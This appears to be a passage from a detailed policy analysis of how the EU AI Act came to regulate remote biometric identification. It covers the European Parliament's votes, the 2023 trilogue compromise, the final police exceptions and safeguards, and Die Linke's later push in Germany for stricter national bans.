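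Two conservatives in Parliament, Axel Voss of Germany and Deirdre Clune of Ireland, both from the EPP, proposed rewriting the third exception and the permission rules instead of deleting them. Hahn expected the main resistance to come from the member states, which she said wanted the tools for "good causes". She said Germany was the only government in the Council that opposed them, because of its coalition agreement. An open letter from the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union quotes the governing parties' pledge to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces through EU law.

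## The votes of 2023, the trilogue and the resulting law

### Renew changes its mind

The social democrats, the Greens and The Left did not have enough votes to pass a ban on remote biometric identification (RBI). They held 249 of 705 seats, going by the group sizes in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a record of Parliament's final vote in March 2024. Adding the 102 seats of Renew, the liberal group, makes 351, two short of a majority if every member voted, so The Left's 37 seats mattered more on this question than on most.

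Renew came to support a ban in 2022. Early that year Tudorache still opposed one and saw a legitimate role for face recognition in policing. By June he had co-signed amendments to delete the Commission's three exceptions, and in September he told Politico that "the mood has changed" and that most of his group wanted a ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. He argued that police exemptions would be very difficult to control. This was a weaker commitment than Ernst's, because someone who opposes exemptions on those grounds may accept them once the safeguards look good enough.

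Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that the EPP had also obtained an exception for post RBI in the negotiations, so that investigators could search recordings if a court agreed. The Left's ban had no such exception.

Much of the rest of the compromise text resembled what Ernst had signed. It banned real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for everyone, not only the police, and dropped all three of the Commission's exceptions. It also banned face databases built by untargeted scraping and adopted the idea of biometrics-based data. But other groups had tabled similar amendments, so it is hard to tell how much came from The Left. The compromise left out The Left's ban on selling RBI systems and its test of what a system is "capable of" doing, and it did not cover online spaces. The sales ban and the test would have caused the problem with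 glasses for blind people, so omitting them made Parliament's text narrower but easier to defend.

### Ernst votes against

On 11 May 2023 the two committees adopted the text by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Ernst voted against it, as the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) shows. So did Konečná and two other members of The Left, Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Miguel Urbán Crespo. The group's other two voters, Malin Björk and José Gusmão, abstained.

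The other three votes against came from the right, including one from Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who argued in plenary a month later that police should be able to use real-time AI to stop terrorist attacks and kidnappings. Patrick Breyer, Ernst's ally on face recognition, voted in favour. Because 83 members voted for the text, The Left could protest without putting the ban at risk.

Konečná explained her objections in the plenary debate on 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Most did not concern cameras in the street. She complained that AI used to choose job applicants, dismiss workers or decide who gets into a school would not always count as high-risk, and that employers could monitor staff without their consent. She said she and Ernst had tabled further amendments, and that she could not support the law without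 them.

Ernst's speech that day is the clearest dated statement of her position. She warned that without strict rules AI would become a plaything of the powerful, and called for a complete ban on all face recognition technologies, "not only in real time, but also afterwards". She probably meant their use for surveillance in public, which she had just been talking about. Taken literally, the ban would also cover unlocking a phone with face recognition, which none of her amendments would have banned.

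She also said her side would not agree to any law that helped perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders. The committees' text had no ban on profiling migrants. She didn't mention her committee vote, but these two objections would be enough to explain it.

### The plenary vote of June 2023

A week before the plenary vote, the EPP surprised the other groups by tabling amendments to bring back exceptions for real-time RBI. Agence Europe lists three: missing people, suspects in serious crimes and terrorist threats. Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, told the plenary that the group wanted only two, for missing children and terrorism. In the same debate, his colleague Jeroen Lenaers added serious criminals. The difference matters because only the exception for suspects could keep cameras running all year.

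Lenaers argued that 76% of abducted children who are killed die within three hours. This is a good reason to search quickly, but it is not evidence that face recognition would find the child in time, and he gave no case in which it had.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked Schwab whether it was right to stab his own group's negotiators in the back. Schwab replied that the EPP had also asked in committee for a separate vote on the exceptions, so nobody should have been surprised. Petar Vitanov, for the social democrats, said the amendments would make the bans meaningless.

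Parliament rejected the exceptions on 14 June and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The totals do not show how Ernst voted. The Left had more than 28 members, so some of them must have abstained, stayed away or voted in favour.

Attempts to make the text stricter also failed. Members rejected a ban on automated behavioural surveillance, meaning software that looks for unusual behaviour in public, by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions (Breyer, *Historic vote*, 2023). If 15 members had switched sides, the ban would have passed. Parliament also declined to ban systems that profile people to judge whether they pose a threat in migration, asylum and border control (Aszódi, *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*). The digital rights group Access Now, in *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), credits members with adding border surveillance and predictive analytics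 in migration to the high-risk list, but argues that this still left migrants with fewer protections than everyone else.

### The trilogue

The trilogue began on the evening of the vote. Parliament's negotiators were in a weak position on RBI because the Council and the Commission both wanted exceptions. The Council's position of December 2022 still allowed police use and excluded national security from the Act. Some governments had pushed for more. Biometric Update describes a draft that would have let police use live face recognition against any "substantial threat" to critical infrastructure. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, supported police use in specific cases, as did Parliament's largest group. She told the BBC after Parliament's vote that these cases should include terrorism and missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves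 AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

The last round of trilogue talks took 37 hours (Agence Europe, *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence*, 2024) and ended in a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament's negotiators gave up the complete ban on real-time remote biometric identification (RBI). Article 5 of the final Act bans only police use, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and locating or identifying suspects in serious crimes.

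They did get these exceptions narrowed. For suspects, the final Act lists 16 kinds of offence instead of the Commission's 32, and requires a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. Fraud, forging documents and helping people to enter a country illegally are no longer on the list. A threat to critical infrastructure is not a separate exception, although a recital explains that serious disruption can endanger lives and so qualify.

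Police searching for a kidnapped child at a railway station, for example, can use live RBI only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority. They may use the software only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. In an emergency they can start without permission, but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything, including the matches. The Commission's proposal had not covered what happens after a refusal.

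Two of the weaknesses that critics saw in the proposal remain in the Act. It sets no maximum length for a search, so a lenient authority could still renew permission repeatedly. It also generally requires two people to confirm a match, but member states can exempt the police by law if they consider this disproportionate. Von der Leyen had presented the two-person rule as one of the main safeguards.

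### The dispute over recordings

Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for Renew, accused the Council of changing the deal on post RBI when it wrote out the full text. In Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, she says the negotiators had agreed that police would need a court's approval and could use post RBI only for a defined list of crimes. The text of 22 December let them search recordings without that approval. Hahn called this an "attack on civil rights". The article gives only her account, so it does not settle whether the Council broke a clear agreement or filled in something the negotiators had left vague.

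The rule is now in Article 26, and Hahn's complaint applies to much of it. If somebody breaks a bank's window during a demonstration and a camera records it, the police can compare the recorded face with their photographs to get a name. They need no permission, because the Act exempts the first identification of a potential suspect if it rests on verifiable facts linked to the offence, which need not be serious. If the police then search other recordings to find out where the suspect went, they need permission from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can ask for it up to 48 hours after they start the search.

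The Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, so the police cannot simply identify everyone who marched. How much this protects the marchers depends on the offence. Breaking a window may involve only one person, but if the offence is blocking a road, the police could treat hundreds of people as suspects and look up each of them without permission. Most of the harm to someone who wants to protest anonymously comes from the first search, because it can reveal who they are.

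Karen Melchior, Renew's lead negotiator in the legal affairs committee, takes a much more favourable view in *AI Act*. She writes that Parliament closed the loopholes in the Commission's proposal and that police must now have a mandate before they track people. Her claim about the mandate is largely true of live cameras, but not of the first search in a recording.

### What became of the four main demands

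| Demand | The Left's amendments | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI | Ban on use and sale, with no exceptions | Ban on use by anyone in public, with no exceptions | Ban on police use, with three exceptions; other uses are high-risk |
| Post RBI | Same ban as for real-time | Ban, except for police investigating serious crimes with a court's permission | High-risk; police need permission for some searches |
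| Categorisation and emotion recognition | Bans on sorting by protected traits and on all emotion recognition | Bans on sorting by sensitive traits, and on emotion recognition by police, at borders, at work and in education | Bans on inferring certain traits, and on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| Migration and security | Bans on profiling migrants and on forecasts used to stop migration; no military exemption | No ban on profiling migrants; more migration uses high-risk; military exemption kept | Most migration uses high-risk; military, defence and national security exempt |

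The final Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban does not apply to the sorting of biometric data by police. The clothing chain whose camera picks advertisements by customers' apparent ethnicity would almost certainly break the ban. It could no longer defend itself by arguing that its measurements identify nobody, because the final definition of biometric data does not require that they identify anyone. The negotiators closed this gap by changing the existing definition instead of adding a new class of data, as The Left had wanted.

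The ban does not cover sorting people by sex or age, so the same camera could still choose advertisements on that basis. A till could also still check whether a customer is old enough to buy beer, which The Left's text would have banned.

Parliament had voted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards, but the final Act lets them use it. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. It therefore treats an AI lie detector for asylum interviews as a high-risk system, as the Commission had proposed.

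The Left did worst on migration and security. It had already lost on migration in Parliament, so the negotiators had no ban on profiling migrants to defend. On security, the final Act exempts national security as well as military uses, which puts it further from The Left's text than the Commission's proposal was. However, a recital makes clear that if a company develops face recognition for an army and then sells it to the police, the Act applies as soon as anyone uses it for law enforcement.

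### The final vote

Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu lists 21 members of The Left as voting against, 4 in favour, 4 abstaining and 8 not voting. These totals do not show how Ernst voted. The Greens, who had wanted much the same ban, voted 58 to 6 in favour.

The Left called the law "not ambitious enough" and accused members of bowing to Big Tech, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). The charge about Big Tech does not fit the biometric rules well, because the pressure for police exceptions came mainly from governments and the EPP.

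The Council adopted the law on 21 May, and it entered into force in August 2024, a few weeks after Ernst had left Parliament.

### Since the bans took effect

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. That summer, live face recognition went into regular use around the main station in Frankfurt, a first for Germany according to Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026), in *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*. Die Linke tabled this motion in the German Bundestag on 17 March 2026. They call Frankfurt a breach in the dam. They give no figures on whom the cameras have found or how many strangers they have flagged, so the case offers little evidence yet about false alarms. It does show that German police were prepared to install the equipment once they could.

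Member states can pass stricter rules than the Act on both live and recorded searches. On 20 March 2024, a week after the final vote in Strasbourg, Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues (2024) from Die Linke asked the German government in *Anonymität erhalten* to draft a national ban on remote identification and emotion recognition in public. They had some reason for hope, since the governing parties had rejected biometric surveillance in their coalition agreement and several of those parties' members of parliament had publicly supported stricter national limits.

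No ban followed, and in 2026 Vogtschmidt and colleagues asked for one again, this time to cover biometric categorisation as well. By then Germany had a new government. Its draft law to implement the AI Act contained no limits on RBI, and its interior ministry had drawn up plans to give federal police wide powers to use it. Die Linke was in opposition both times, with 28 of more than 700 seats in 2024 and 64 of 630 in 2026. Such a Bundestag motion can only call on the government to act.

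At EU level, both motions ask for a moratorium. In 2020 Ernst had tried to replace a moratorium with a ban, so her party is now asking the EU for the weaker measure. It may think a moratorium has a better chance.

Some of the criticism in the motions is overstated. Both criticise the Act for letting police use live recognition to find a person merely suspected of a crime, but do not mention that the crime must be on the list of 16. Their stronger criticism is that the Act, like the Commission's proposal, does not define where "real-time" ends. The final definition includes "limited short delays" but gives no maximum length.

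The ban on scraping also has gaps. German ministers want police to be able to search the internet for a face. An expert report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch concluded in September 2025 that such searches are not practicable without first building a database, which the Act forbids if the pictures come from untargeted scraping. In January 2026 the Bundestag's research service largely agreed but pointed to ways round the ban, as Vogtschmidt and colleagues report. The ban covers only faces, so a database of voices or gaits would be legal. It also does not apply if software without AI collects the pictures, or if the police collect them for a targeted investigation. Ernst had signed a proposal for a separate ban on police use of private face databases, which would have closed part of this gap, but the final Act does not contain it.

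Enforcement is also a problem. Vogtschmidt and colleagues blame the supervisory authorities for the continued spread of PimEyes, a website where anyone can search for a face. They consider the site illegal under both data protection law and the AI Act.

Die Linke wanted the German government to press for the moratorium in negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a regulation to amend the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to give companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, and left the biometric bans in Article 5 unchanged. But the delay would also affect RBI, because the rule on police searches of recordings is one of the high-risk rules. That rule, due to apply from August 2026, could have started as late as December 2027 under the Commission's proposal. Until the rule applies, the AI Act does not require police to get permission for any search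 of recordings, and only national law and data protection law limit what they can do.
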